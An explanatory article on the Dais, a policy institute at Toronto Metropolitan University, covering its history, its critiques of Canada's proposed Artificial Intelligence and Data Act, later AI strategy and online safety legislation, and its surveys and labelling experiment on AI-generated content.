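# The Dais at Toronto Metropolitan University and Canadian AI policy

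## The organisation and the AI bill it set out to change

The Dais is a public policy think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU). Its staff study technology, education and democracy, and run training programmes for people who want to work in public life. The Dais wants Canadian organisations to use more artificial intelligence (AI) and Canadian governments to oversee it more firmly, two aims that can conflict. It combines them when describing its purpose, writing of "adopting new technology to grow our economy and governing it responsibly".

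The Dais developed much of its argument about oversight around the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill the federal government introduced in June 2022 that would have regulated AI in the private sector. The Dais pressed for changes to the bill and ran national surveys on what Canadians wanted from such rules. AIDA died in Parliament in January 2025.

### A merger of two institutes

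Two bodies at the university that had done rather different work merged in 2023 to form the Dais. Some accounts mistakenly treat it as the Brookfield Institute under a new name.

The older one, the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship, dates from 2015, when TMU was still called Ryerson University. The businessman Jack Cockwell and the Brookfield Partners Foundation gave $16 million (Canadian) to start it. According to the Council of Ontario Universities' *Brookfield Institute for Innovation and Entrepreneurship Celebrates Official Launch*, the institute aimed to make Canada the best country in the world for innovators and entrepreneurs. Its first report, *The Talented Mr. Robot*, was about automation and the Canadian workforce.

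The Leadership Lab followed in 2017. It trained people to work on civic problems and also worked on digital policy. In July 2020 the Lab, the Royal Bank of Canada and a cybersecurity centre, Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, set out the agenda of a joint venture, the Cybersecure Policy Exchange. The announcement, Cybersecure Policy Exchange's *Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, Ryerson Leadership Lab & RBC Launch the Cybersecure Policy* (2020), drew on a survey of 2,000 Canadians about their lives online. The Dais later had its own programme on "secure and responsible" technology policy. Its practice of polling Canadians about technology therefore goes back at least to the Lab's work and owes little to Brookfield.

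The merged body launched in the spring of 2023 at a party called Wonk Prom, attended by more than 400 people. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New public policy and leadership institute officially launches at TMU* (2023) lists three fields of work. "Innovation + Tech" is about economic growth and the responsible use of technology, "Education + Skills" about whether schools and training prepare Canadians for a changing world, and "Democracy + Trust" about public institutions and the people who lead them. AI is relevant to all three. A study of how many firms use AI belongs to the first field, while a study of deepfakes in an election belongs to the third. An organisation that studies both could easily come to want more AI adoption and more regulation at once.

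### Money and rules

TMU supplies about one-seventh of the Dais's revenue. The rest comes from outside funders, usually for a particular project. The Dais's published terms require funders to leave it full editorial control and let it stay non-partisan, and the work must not "solely serve the commercial interests of a particular funder". The Dais refuses money from political parties, organisations with explicit ties to them, and anyone who would restrict its research or recommendations. It promises to name each project's financial supporters on everything it publishes from that project.

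These rules are sensible but leave some latitude. The word "solely" allows research that serves a funder's commercial interests along with other ends. The ban on party money does not cover money from governments, which parties run. The Dais also enforces the rules itself, through an internal review. The promise to name funders is the most useful rule for outside readers, who can compare who paid for a report with what it recommends.

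### Leadership, and a move into politics

Karim Bardeesy led the Dais from its launch until 2025. He had come to the university from Ontario politics. *About Karim Bardeesy*, on his website, lists posts as deputy principal secretary to Premier Kathleen Wynne and executive director of policy under Wynne and Premier Dalton McGuinty, both Liberals. At the end of March 2025, the Dais (2025) announced in its newsletter that he was taking five weeks' leave to run in the federal election. He won a Toronto seat for the Liberal Party on April 28 and left the Dais permanently in May.

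André Côté, until then director of policy and research, took over as acting and then interim executive director. Bardeesy (2025) described him as "experienced and committed" in *So long, and thanks for everything*. That December, Côté (2025) signed the Dais's year-end message as executive director.

Bardeesy has been Parliamentary Secretary to the Minister of Industry since June 4, 2025, and was reappointed on May 29, 2026, according to the House of Commons' *Roles* page. A parliamentary secretary is an MP who helps a minister with parliamentary business. The minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), drafted AIDA and would have enforced it. Since June 2025, Bardeesy has also sat on the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which studied the act.

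The Dais's founding director had Liberal ties before, during and after his time there, and one of the organisation's former leaders now has easy access to the minister. These connections are relevant to its independence. Its non-partisanship rule covers money and the conduct of the work but not where staff go next, so the founding director's candidacy did not break it.

It is harder to conclude from this that the Dais's views on AI are the Liberal Party's. AIDA was a Liberal government's bill, and the Dais pressed for changes to it while Bardeesy was in charge. The bill died some months before he won his seat, so his present office cannot have influenced that criticism. There is less evidence for the period since. The summer 2026 newsletter (Côté, 2026) linked to a *Globe and Mail* article on the government's new AI strategy. In the article, Côté and Viet Vu, who manages the Dais's economic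 research, argued that Ottawa must confront public anxiety about job losses and show that it is tracking AI's effects as well as promoting its benefits. This is fairly gentle, but still public, criticism of the government Bardeesy serves. Party loyalty would be easier to detect in the topics the Dais chose not to study, which outsiders cannot see.

### What AIDA would have done

AIDA was the third of three proposed acts in Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The other two would have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses and created a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister then responsible for ISED, sponsored the bill, which had its first reading on June 16, 2022.

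According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the act would have applied only to the private sector, and only to AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions and any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. The cabinet could have added further exemptions by regulation.

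Most of the duties fell on what the bill called high-impact systems. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to employers across Canada. It would first have had to work out whether its product was a high-impact system. If so, it had to:

- set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and then monitor whether those measures worked;
- publish a plain-language description of the system, covering its uses, its outputs and the safeguards around it;
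- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The bill defined a high-impact system only as one that met criteria the cabinet would later set in regulations, so a company could read the whole act and still not know whether the main duties applied to its product. The bill also left the definition of "material harm" to regulations, and it used the term "serious harm" without defining it.

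The bill did define "harm" on its own, as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. "Biased output" meant, roughly, output that treats an individual worse, without justification, on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex. These definitions would reasonably cover an applicant whom the ranking software marked down because of her sex. But if a flood of synthetic news reports made a town's voters distrust a local election, the town would be harmed, and it might still be impossible to find one resident with a provable injury. Critics of the bill called this kind of harm to a group, community or institution "collective harm", and the definition did not cover it.

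The minister was responsible for enforcement and could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense, and order a high-impact system out of use if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill also provided for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. According to the Library of Parliament, the minister could designate a senior official as commissioner and delegate powers to that person, but did not have to do either. Because ISED also has the job of promoting Canadian industry, the same department would have been promoting companies and enforcing the law against them.

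The penalties were still heavy. A company that broke its duties under the main part of the act faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For a few more serious offences, the maximum fine rose to $25 million or 5 percent, and individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day. One such offence was making available a system that caused serious physical or psychological harm, while knowing that such harm was likely or being reckless about the risk.

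### The minister's amendments

The House of Commons approved Bill C-27 in principle on April 24, 2023, in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to INDU. The bill already looked dated by then because it predated ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and had no provisions aimed at such general-purpose systems.

Champagne appeared before INDU on September 26, 2023, and said the government would consider amendments. Two days later the committee asked for drafts. He replied on October 3 with a letter that outlined the changes without giving their full wording. Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications new law will*, reported that AIDA's main requirements would now apply to tools used in health care, policing, and justice and employment decisions, and to content moderation and search algorithms. The lawyer Walsh noted in a summary for clients that the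 letter also proposed to drop companies' duty to assess for themselves whether a system was high-impact.

The full text for AIDA came eight weeks later, on November 28, in a further letter, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) accompanied with a guide to the reasoning. In place of the missing definition there was now a schedule of seven classes of use:

1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
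2. decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what price and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people, or to judge their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which other rules already covered;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
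7. help for police officers in their law enforcement work.

The company with the ranking software would have found its answer in the first line. The cabinet could still have added, changed or deleted classes by regulation, but only after weighing set criteria, including effects on human rights and wider social harms.

Other amendments divided the duties among those who build a machine learning model, those who put a system on the market and those who run it, so that a developer would not have to answer for everything a customer did later. Before releasing a general-purpose system, the developer would have to assess the foreseeable risks, test the safeguards, have a third party assess its compliance, and make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise the system's text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. Any system that a person might mistake for a human would have to identify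 itself as AI.

On paper, the commissioner gained considerable powers to compel documents, carry out audits, enter premises and test systems, along with a duty to report every year. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged in its guide that some critics saw a conflict of interest between enforcing the act and the department's economic priorities. Its response only partly addressed that concern, because the minister would still issue the orders requiring companies to fix problems the commissioner investigated, and the commissioner's office would remain inside the department.

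Two features of the original bill remained largely intact. Government bodies' own use of AI stayed outside the act, although a private company that sold a high-impact system to a police force or a court would now be covered. The definition of harm also stayed the same. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows this by merging the old and new wording into one document. Somewhat oddly, the cabinet would therefore have had to consider harm to society when deciding which systems belonged on the list, but a company with a listed system would have had to manage only the risks of harm to individuals and of biased output.

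So there are two versions of AIDA, the one from June 2022 and the one Champagne proposed in the autumn of 2023, and criticism of the first does not always apply to the second. For instance, the complaint that nobody could tell what "high-impact" meant was strong in 2022 but much weaker after November 2023.

Champagne wrote in the November letter, "It is pivotal that we pass AIDA now." INDU studied Bill C-27 for another ten months. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* page lists 34 committee meetings on it, the last on September 26, 2024. The committee never sent the bill back to the House, so the full House never voted on the amendments. When the parliamentary session ended on January 6, 2025, every government bill still in progress died, including C-27, with both AIDA and the privacy reforms.

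## Whether Canada needs a dedicated AI law, and who should enforce it

The Dais wanted Canada to have an AI law, but it objected that the AIDA bill covered too little and gave enforcement to the wrong authority.

The Dais developed this complaint over about a year. In November 2022, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) published a first critique of the bill, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*. They came from the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, which later became part of the Dais, and from research centres at McGill and Princeton universities. In October 2023, the Dais and McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy invited more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry to a one-day roundtable on possible amendments. The roundtable led to their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), written for INDU. Sam Andrey,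 the Dais's managing director, and Christelle Tessono also testified before the committee.

The submission raises five objections. It responds to the outline that Champagne sent INDU on October 3, 2023, not to the full amendments of November 28, which met some of those objections.

### What the law should cover

The first objection was that high-impact systems were undefined. The submission proposed a list of systems that would always count as high-impact, factors for judging others, and a power to add to the list by regulation. The November 28 amendments contained nearly the same provisions, and the remaining disagreement was over which systems belonged on the list.

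Roundtable participants worried that the list left out financial services and immigration. The worry about finance looks overstated, because one of the minister's seven classes covered decisions about whether to provide someone with a service and at what price, which would seem to include decisions made by a bank's lending software. Champagne also proposed to regulate biometric systems that claim to detect a person's state of mind as high-impact. The Dais and its partner wanted them banned, citing research calling the practice pseudoscience. This objection is stronger, because monitoring and risk reduction are of little use for a product that cannot do what its seller claims.

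They also pointed out that a list of uses misses harm done while a company is building a system. Facebook, for example, developed its DeepFace facial recognition system with 4 million images from 4,000 users without asking for their consent. Workers who label violent and abusive material for AI developers can suffer anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

The next objection concerned systems not on the list. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers. It bans some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It requires chatbots and deepfake generators to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and adds no new duties for minimal-risk systems. The Dais and its partner wanted something similar for Canada, with bans in the top tier and basic transparency and accountability rules for lower-impact systems.

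Champagne's amendments partly did this by adding a disclosure rule for human-like AI and duties for general-purpose systems. They did not add a tier of banned uses, which Tessono still wanted when she testified. The case for rules on lower-impact systems is harder to assess because the submission did not specify the minimum requirements. It warned against burdening small and medium businesses with reporting, but a small software company could not have estimated the cost of complying.

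### Police facial recognition

Andrey told INDU that excluding government bodies' own use of AI from the act created a double standard, and he gave police facial recognition as an example.

Suppose a company sells a police force software that compares photographs of suspects with a database of faces. Under the amended bill, only the company would have had the duties for high-impact systems. Yet the police force makes many of the most important decisions. It chooses which photographs to search, how close a match must be before an officer acts on it, and whether to use the software on a crowd of protesters, so even a well-tested product could contribute to a wrongful arrest.

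Police are subject to other laws, including privacy statutes and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. These laws let people challenge an abuse but do not impose AIDA's duty to assess an AI system's risks and monitor the safeguards. The federal government also has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for some departments that use AI. The Dais and its partner objected that the directive does not cover internal uses such as hiring and is not legally enforceable.

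In 2022, Tessono and colleagues wanted AIDA to cover government institutions. The 2023 submission instead accepted the bill's private-sector scope and called for separate legislation on the public sector and political parties, after proper consultation. This was probably the better proposal. A commissioner inside the industry department would have been badly placed to supervise the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and Andrey conceded that extending the bill to government "would not be an easy amendment job". The drawback was that the gap would stay open until Parliament passed a second law, and that law, being federal, might not cover the many police forces that provinces and municipalities run.

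### Election interference

The fourth objection was that AIDA defined harm only as injury or loss to an individual. Andrey said this would miss harms such as election interference, environmental damage and collective harm to children.

Someone could use AI to produce hundreds of false local news reports saying that a town's polling stations have moved, and a social media company's ranking system could spread them. Ranking systems were on the minister's list, so the company would have had to manage the risk of harm. But a resident who believed a report and missed the vote would have suffered no physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. Even if she came forward, neither her lost vote nor the collective harm to the town would have counted as harm under the act.

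The amended bill's labelling duty for general-purpose systems might have helped a little, but only if the culprit used a compliant developer's system and could not remove the label.

The proposed amendment would have extended the definition of harm to groups and communities. The government's own directive already considers risks to "individuals or communities". Roundtable participants admitted that such harm can be difficult to establish, and the submission did not offer a test for it. The lack of a test is a serious gap if people can be fined or imprisoned under the definition, because a company needs to know what it must not do. It is less serious for AIDA's main duties, which were to identify and reduce risks in advance. A platform can reasonably be expected to consider how its ranking system might affect an election, even if nobody could later prove how many votes changed.

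### Who appoints the regulator

The last objection, and the one that drew the strongest language at the roundtable, was about the AI and Data Commissioner's dependence on the minister. One description of the arrangement at the roundtable was "the most glaring travesty" of the act. The submission compared three ways in which Ottawa appoints regulators:

| Type of appointment | How it works | Existing examples |
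|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | The government consults all party leaders, and the House of Commons, the Senate or both approve the choice | Auditor General, Privacy Commissioner |
| Governor in Council | After an open selection process, the minister recommends a candidate, cabinet approves and the Governor General makes the appointment | Competition Commissioner, chair of the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator |
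| Ministerial | The responsible minister approves the choice | Director responsible for the Investment Canada Act |

AIDA would have let a single minister choose the commissioner. The 2022 report called for an independent agent of Parliament, with a separate tribunal to impose penalties. The 2023 submission recommended a parliamentary appointment or, failing that, one by the Governor in Council, and Tessono asked for the latter in her testimony. This compromise would have given up a good deal, since cabinet would still have made the choice, but it would have stopped the minister from choosing alone.

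An independent regulator is of limited use if it never hears about problems. AIDA had no complaints process. The minister needed reasonable grounds to open an investigation, but the bill did not explain where those grounds would come from. The Dais and its partner wanted individuals and groups to be able to complain directly to the commissioner, and they wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also wanted the commissioner to audit systems pre-emptively, before anyone suspected a breach. Such audits matter most for people who are unlikely to complain because they do not know that AI has affected them, such as a job applicant marked down by ranking software.

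Under the original bill, a company ordered to undergo an audit could conduct it itself or hire an auditor of its choice. The submission cited research showing that audits are worse when the audited company selects and pays the auditor. The amendments partly addressed this by letting the commissioner carry out audits and test systems. Tessono thought the new powers were still "far from enough" and wanted the commissioner to receive complaints, impose penalties and propose regulations too.

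ISED argued, reasonably, that because AI was changing quickly, the people writing the rules needed to work closely with those enforcing them. Most of AIDA's detail was to come later in regulations, and officials who saw companies struggling with a rule could have corrected it sooner than a distant agency could. The Dais replied that the government could keep making policy while someone independent made decisions about particular companies. Canada already does this with competition law. The Commissioner of Competition is appointed by the Governor in Council and works within ISED's portfolio, which shows that a commissioner can work closely with policy staff without serving at the minister's discretion.

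### Pass it, narrow it or start again

Others disagreed with the Dais about what to do with the bill as a whole. AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit, urged Parliament to amend AIDA and pass it because of the risks from frontier systems, the most capable AI models of the day. On this argument, if such systems might soon cause irreversible harm, a flawed law with a working regulator, which Parliament could amend later, is worth more than a better law several years later.

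Industry feared overreach, and parts of the bill justified that fear. The high-impact class for decisions about services and prices could have included much ordinary business software, and cabinet could have added more classes later. Fines could reach several percent of global revenue. A small company might reasonably have avoided useful software rather than pay lawyers to find out whether it was high-impact. The Dais's proposals would have brought more systems under regulation, although clearer rules and an independent regulator would also have had some appeal for business.

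Many civil society groups thought the process was too flawed for amendments to fix. In September 2023, 45 organisations and experts asked Champagne to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and consider it separately. ISED had held no public consultation before introducing the bill, so people who expected AI to harm them had no say in which harms it covered. Consultation might have exposed several of the gaps described above. Tessono supported the split. She cited the Assembly of First Nations, which had reminded the committee of the government's commitment to develop laws in consultation with Indigenous peoples. The Dais's position was less definite. It criticised the lack of consultation but offered its amendments in case the bill went ahead.

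These groups had different harms in mind. The Dais and its partner wrote mostly about existing problems, such as discrimination, deepfakes, intrusive biometrics and poor working conditions. Their five objections do not cover the risk of a much more capable system causing a catastrophe. Someone worried about discrimination today might prefer to wait two years for a law that protects the right people, but someone who expects far more dangerous systems within those two years would not. The groups' practical proposals still overlap, because a commissioner who can inspect a system without waiting for a complaint would be useful against both kinds of risk.

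Canada passed neither AIDA nor a better law. The case for amending and passing AIDA therefore looks stronger than it did in 2023, though the bill's supporters could not have known then that the alternative was no law.

### The Dais turns to existing regulators

By 2025 the new government had signalled that another dedicated AI bill would not be a priority. The Dais's *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, sent that year, did not call for reviving one. AI is used in health, finance, national security and many other fields, and the Dais now thought it "unrealistic for a single commissioner, agency, or law" to govern all of it.

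The Dais recommended that existing agencies work out how their rules apply to AI and identify the gaps. The Privacy Commissioner, the Competition Bureau and a proposed online safety regulator would need enough money and technical staff to enforce the law, and a formal way of working together. New privacy and online safety laws would deal with the most urgent harms, including deepfakes, disinformation and risks to children. The Dais named the United Kingdom's 2023 framework as a possible model. Under that framework, existing regulators apply shared principles in their own fields, initially without a new AI statute.

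The 2023 submission had already warned that the commissioner's work was too much for one person and recommended spreading responsibilities across departments. Some roundtable participants had wanted to give the job to the Privacy Commissioner. The Dais still insisted on "strong and independent oversight" and rejected self-regulation by companies.

The 2025 recommendations no longer include a list of banned uses or a law on the government's own use of AI. In 2023, the Dais called the Directive on Automated Decision-Making unenforceable. Two years later, it listed the updated directive among the existing measures the new strategy should build on.

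AIDA would have made the software company look for bias whether or not anyone complained. Human rights and privacy regulators can already act against discrimination and misuse of personal data, but much of their work begins with a complaint, and the job applicant may have no reason to make one. The Dais's plan could eventually help her if regulators identified this gap and Parliament filled it.

The Dais therefore appears to have adjusted its position to politics. It still wanted someone independent of industry to enforce binding rules, but it gave up an important part of its earlier position, at least for the time being: general duties that would apply before harm occurs. It presented the new approach as both better suited to AI and more achievable. The argument about AI's breadth is sound, but it was equally sound in 2023, when the Dais was asking for an AI commissioner.

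### What Ottawa offered in 2026

The government released its strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) accepts much of the Dais's general reasoning, including that people will not use technology they consider dangerous. It promises new privacy and online safety laws, protection for elections against AI-enabled misinformation, and continued support for technical standards, all of which the Dais had asked for. It also includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products.

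The strategy matches the Dais's plan less closely on enforcement. The key actions in its chapter on protecting Canadians do not include a review by existing regulators of the gaps in their powers, which was central to the Dais's plan. The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) was harsher. In it, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, called the framework "largely voluntary" and noted that AIDA, despite its flaws, had set clear requirements for companies. Maroussia Lévesque, a doctoral candidate in AI governance at Harvard, thought the government had learned the wrong lesson from AIDA's failure and should have consulted properly, then written comprehensive duties. The Dais had argued for something similar in 2023.

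The Dais's public comments have focused on other parts of the strategy. Côté and Vu's article in the *Globe and Mail* was about jobs and public anxiety. Before the strategy's release, Côté and Naylor wrote about schools in *Canada's AI Strategy Must Address the Technology's Use in K-12 Education*. The Dais does not appear to have published a position on Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which came six days after the strategy.

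Bill C-34 is the nearest thing Canada now has to an AI safety bill. CIPPIC (2026), an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, lists five main elements:

- a minimum age of 16 for accounts on designated social media services, with age checks;
- duties for platforms to deal with online harms;
- age checks on pornography sites;
- rules for AI chatbots;
- a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada.

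Bill C-34's chatbot rules include a crisis intervention requirement and a ban on posing as a human, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The ban resembles a duty in the amended AIDA. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum for offences at $20 million or 5 percent.

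The bill meets several of the Dais's 2025 requests, particularly on children, chatbots and a dedicated online safety regulator. It does little about the cases that exposed AIDA's limits. It contains nothing on hiring software or police facial recognition, both of which are on CIPPIC's list. False election reports would circulate on services the bill regulates, but it would help only if the platforms' duties covered that kind of content.

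Some of the arguments about AIDA have returned. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objects that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to future regulations. For instance, platforms can earn an exemption from the age limit, but the bill does not set the criteria. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) complains of "limitless powers" for the government and the regulator. The academics Blayne Haggart and Natasha Tusikov have the opposite concern, that the bill trusts large American companies to regulate themselves (Brock University, *Blayne Haggart and Natasha Tusikov discuss concerns over Big Tech self-regulating*, 2026). This time the sponsor is the culture minister, Marc Miller, so the department promoting AI is not in charge of the bill. Even so, the digital rights group OpenMedia has asked MPs to make the Commission more independent (Schuler, *OpenMedia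 to CHPC*).

AI Governance and Safety Canada has responded to the federal AI bill much as it did to AIDA. Its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026).

The promised privacy reform is proceeding separately. Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada* mentions another recent bill, C-36, as part of the same effort to strengthen digital oversight.

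Bill C-34 was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December 2026. The committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, had advised the committee to delay the age limit until the Commission could assess platforms' safety plans. She also wanted the bill to state that those plans must cover addictive design and recommendation systems. Miller said he was open to amendments, and he can largely decide which ones pass because the Liberals now have a majority, which they lacked when AIDA was before INDU.

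## What Canadians say they want, and what the surveys can show

Another of the Dais' arguments for regulation is that Canadians want it. *Calls for Government Action Grow as Online Harms Rise*, its commentary on its 2025 survey, says the public wants platforms "held to account, not left to self-regulate" and that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government has "a clear mandate" to act. The evidence about public opinion comes from a series of national surveys, while an experiment with labels on AI-generated posts provides most of the evidence that companies regulate themselves badly.

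### The Survey of Online Harms

The survey began in 2019, before the merger that created the Dais. It covers the platforms people use, the harms they encounter there and what they want done about them. For the sixth edition, the Dais's *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025), the polling firm Pollara interviewed 2,502 residents of Canada aged 16 and older. Pollara's *The Dais (TMU) releases Sixth National Survey on Online Harms* (2025) gives the interview dates as January 20 to 27, 2025, while the Dais's report gives February. Pollara weighted the answers by age, gender, language and region to match the census.

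The previous edition, *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2024* (Lockhart, Laghaei and Andrey, 2024), reported the answers of 2,501 people from April 2024. They came from an online panel run by another polling company, Leger. Weighting can correct for having too few young people or Quebecers on a panel, but not for other ways in which people who join online panels differ from everyone else. Those differences may matter more than usual in a survey about life online.

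The Dais does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the survey. The most recent survey in its list *Existing Dais AI Work* is from 2025, though the list includes reports from as late as March 2026.

In 2025, 67 percent of respondents said they saw deepfakes at least a few times a year, up from 60 percent in 2024. The share who said they saw them at least a few times a week rose from 23 to 30 percent. People can report only the fakes they notice, so these figures leave out deepfakes that fooled respondents and include any real videos they mistook for fakes.

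In another Dais study, *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) found that 47 percent of respondents saw deepfakes at least weekly, which they presented as double the earlier figure. But they collected their answers in the autumn of 2024, only a couple of months before the survey that found 30 percent, and exposure is unlikely to have fallen by a third over the winter. The gap probably has more to do with who took part, because participants in *Human or AI?* needed a Facebook account and had to use Chrome on a desktop computer. The rise from 60 to 67 percent is more believable because it comes from two editions of the same survey.

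Respondents also rated, from 1 to 9, how much they trusted companies to act in the public's best interest. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was in the bottom group with Meta, X, TikTok and Ticketmaster. No more than 20 percent of respondents had high trust in any of them. Ticketmaster's presence suggests that people can distrust a technology company for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI's low score may also partly reflect unfamiliarity, because in 2024 nearly a third of respondents did not know whether they trusted it.

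In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of respondents wanted platforms to label deepfakes and other synthetic media, and 64 percent strongly supported this. Labelling was popular again in 2025, but so were nearly all the other proposals. Even the least popular, letting the government order platforms to block or promote specific content in a crisis, had 65 percent support. The results therefore give little idea of which measures people care about most.

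### What the 69 percent chose

The survey's best-known result is that 69 percent of respondents wanted the government to make platforms act responsibly. Respondents chose which of two statements better described their view. In the 2024 questionnaire, one began, "Government should intervene in online platforms to require them to act responsibly", and later mentioned reducing harmful content. The other was "Government should not have a role in intervening in online platforms". The Dais tracked the same choice in 2025.

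The two statements are rather lopsided, because the second rules out any government role at all. Someone who wants the government to deal with child sexual abuse material and otherwise leave platforms alone has to pick the first, as does someone who wants a powerful new regulator. The question had no middle option and no "unsure". The 69 percent all reject complete non-intervention, but the question doesn't show how much intervention they want. The Dais' newsletter *2025 Survey of Online Harms Finds that Canadians Want Action* (2025) describes Canadians as "hungry for the government to take action", which is a stronger claim than this question can support.

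Two other pairs of options in the survey did mention a drawback. In one, 68 percent chose reducing hate speech, harassment and false information over protecting free expression. In the other, about two-thirds wanted government to address deliberate falsehoods rather than stay out on the grounds that it cannot decide what is true. These results strengthen the Dais's case, since support hardly fell when respondents had a serious reason to say no.

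About half of respondents chose the pro-regulation statement in all three pairs in 2025, about 15 percent chose the anti-regulation statement every time, and the rest were mixed. If answers to the three questions had been unrelated, only about 31 percent would have chosen the pro-regulation statement every time (0.68 × 0.69 × 0.67). Support for regulating platforms is therefore real, but the share of the public that holds it consistently is closer to half than to 69 percent.

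Reported harms have grown, but support for government intervention, though high, has not grown much. The equivalent figure in 2024 was 68 percent, and a one-point change is well within the error of a survey this size. The 2025 report acknowledges that attitudes have "held steady since 2022", yet its opening summary refers to more Canadians supporting intervention, and the title of the commentary describes calls for action as growing.

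The 2024 edition came closest to asking about a regulator. It listed several ways to give people recourse over platforms' decisions on illegal content and let respondents choose as many as they liked. The most popular, at 51 percent, was a Digital Safety Commissioner who could audit platforms and order them to remove such content. People tend to choose fewer options from a list than they would approve one at a time, so this probably understates support. Still, support for an independent regulator, the policy the Dais has argued for most persistently, was far below the near-universal approval for removing child sexual abuse material.

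When asked who should be most responsible for fixing harmful content, 47 percent of respondents said the platforms and 21 percent said government or political leaders. This is consistent with the Dais's position, because a law can require platforms to fix harmful content, but it is also consistent with hoping that platforms will do so voluntarily.

### An experiment with labels

For *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono recruited 2,472 residents of Canada aged 16 and older from Leger's panel between September 20 and November 21, 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first 50 posts from their own Facebook feeds. The researchers inserted two AI-generated posts into the copy and randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions:

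- the posts had no label;
- a small disclaimer appeared at the top of each post;
- a full-screen label covered each post until the participant chose to remove it.

Participants scrolled through the feed as they normally would and then answered questions about what they had seen. This is a good design because asking people to judge a post, as many label studies do, makes them pay more attention than they usually would on Facebook.

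The small disclaimer had no significant effect on whether people remembered the posts, believed them or said they would share them. When the researchers asked participants how well the labelling had informed them that the content was AI-generated, 39 percent of those who saw the disclaimer called it effective, as did 39 percent of those who saw no label. The second group had no label to rate, which suggests that many participants were guessing, but the guessing should have affected every group about equally.

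With the full-screen label, 60 percent called the labelling effective. The share of people who remembered seeing the posts fell from 46 to 39 percent for the one about the House of Commons and from 67 to 43 percent for the other. Among those who did remember a post, the label made no significant difference to whether they found it accurate or would share it. This result is a little less secure than the others, because people who uncover a post may differ from those who scroll past, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

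Other research also suggests that labelling a message does not always reduce its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read policy messages on subjects such as geoengineering and drug imports. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. AI-generated messages can be true, which makes this finding less alarming. A label about how someone made a post gives readers little reason to doubt what it claims.

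### Do labels reveal a conflict of interest?

In its 2025 submission on the national AI strategy, the Dais used the experiment to argue that self-governance is "clearly insufficient". It reasoned that small labels fail to inform people, while labels that work reduce the engagement that platforms' advertising revenue depends on. Companies therefore have a "central conflict of interest" when they choose their own labels.

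The claim that small labels fail to inform people rests on participants' ratings of the labels. It would be more direct to test whether participants knew that a post was AI-generated. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) measured whether people believed content was AI-generated in an experiment with 911 participants, who saw one of ten label designs or no label. Labels made them more likely to believe it was. So labels can inform people who are looking at a post closely, but the Dais's result is probably the better guide to what happens when people are scrolling.

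The claim about engagement is weaker. A full-screen label tells people that a post is AI-generated, but it also hides the post, and people would probably be less likely to remember any post that took an extra click to see. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed another group that saw a cover with no mention of AI. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, labels changed belief without significantly changing engagement. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a smaller study of 105 people, found that more detailed labels made images seem more transparently presented, again with no loss of engagement. If those results hold on real platforms, companies could inform their users with little loss of engagement, and the conflict would apply mainly to labels that cover content.

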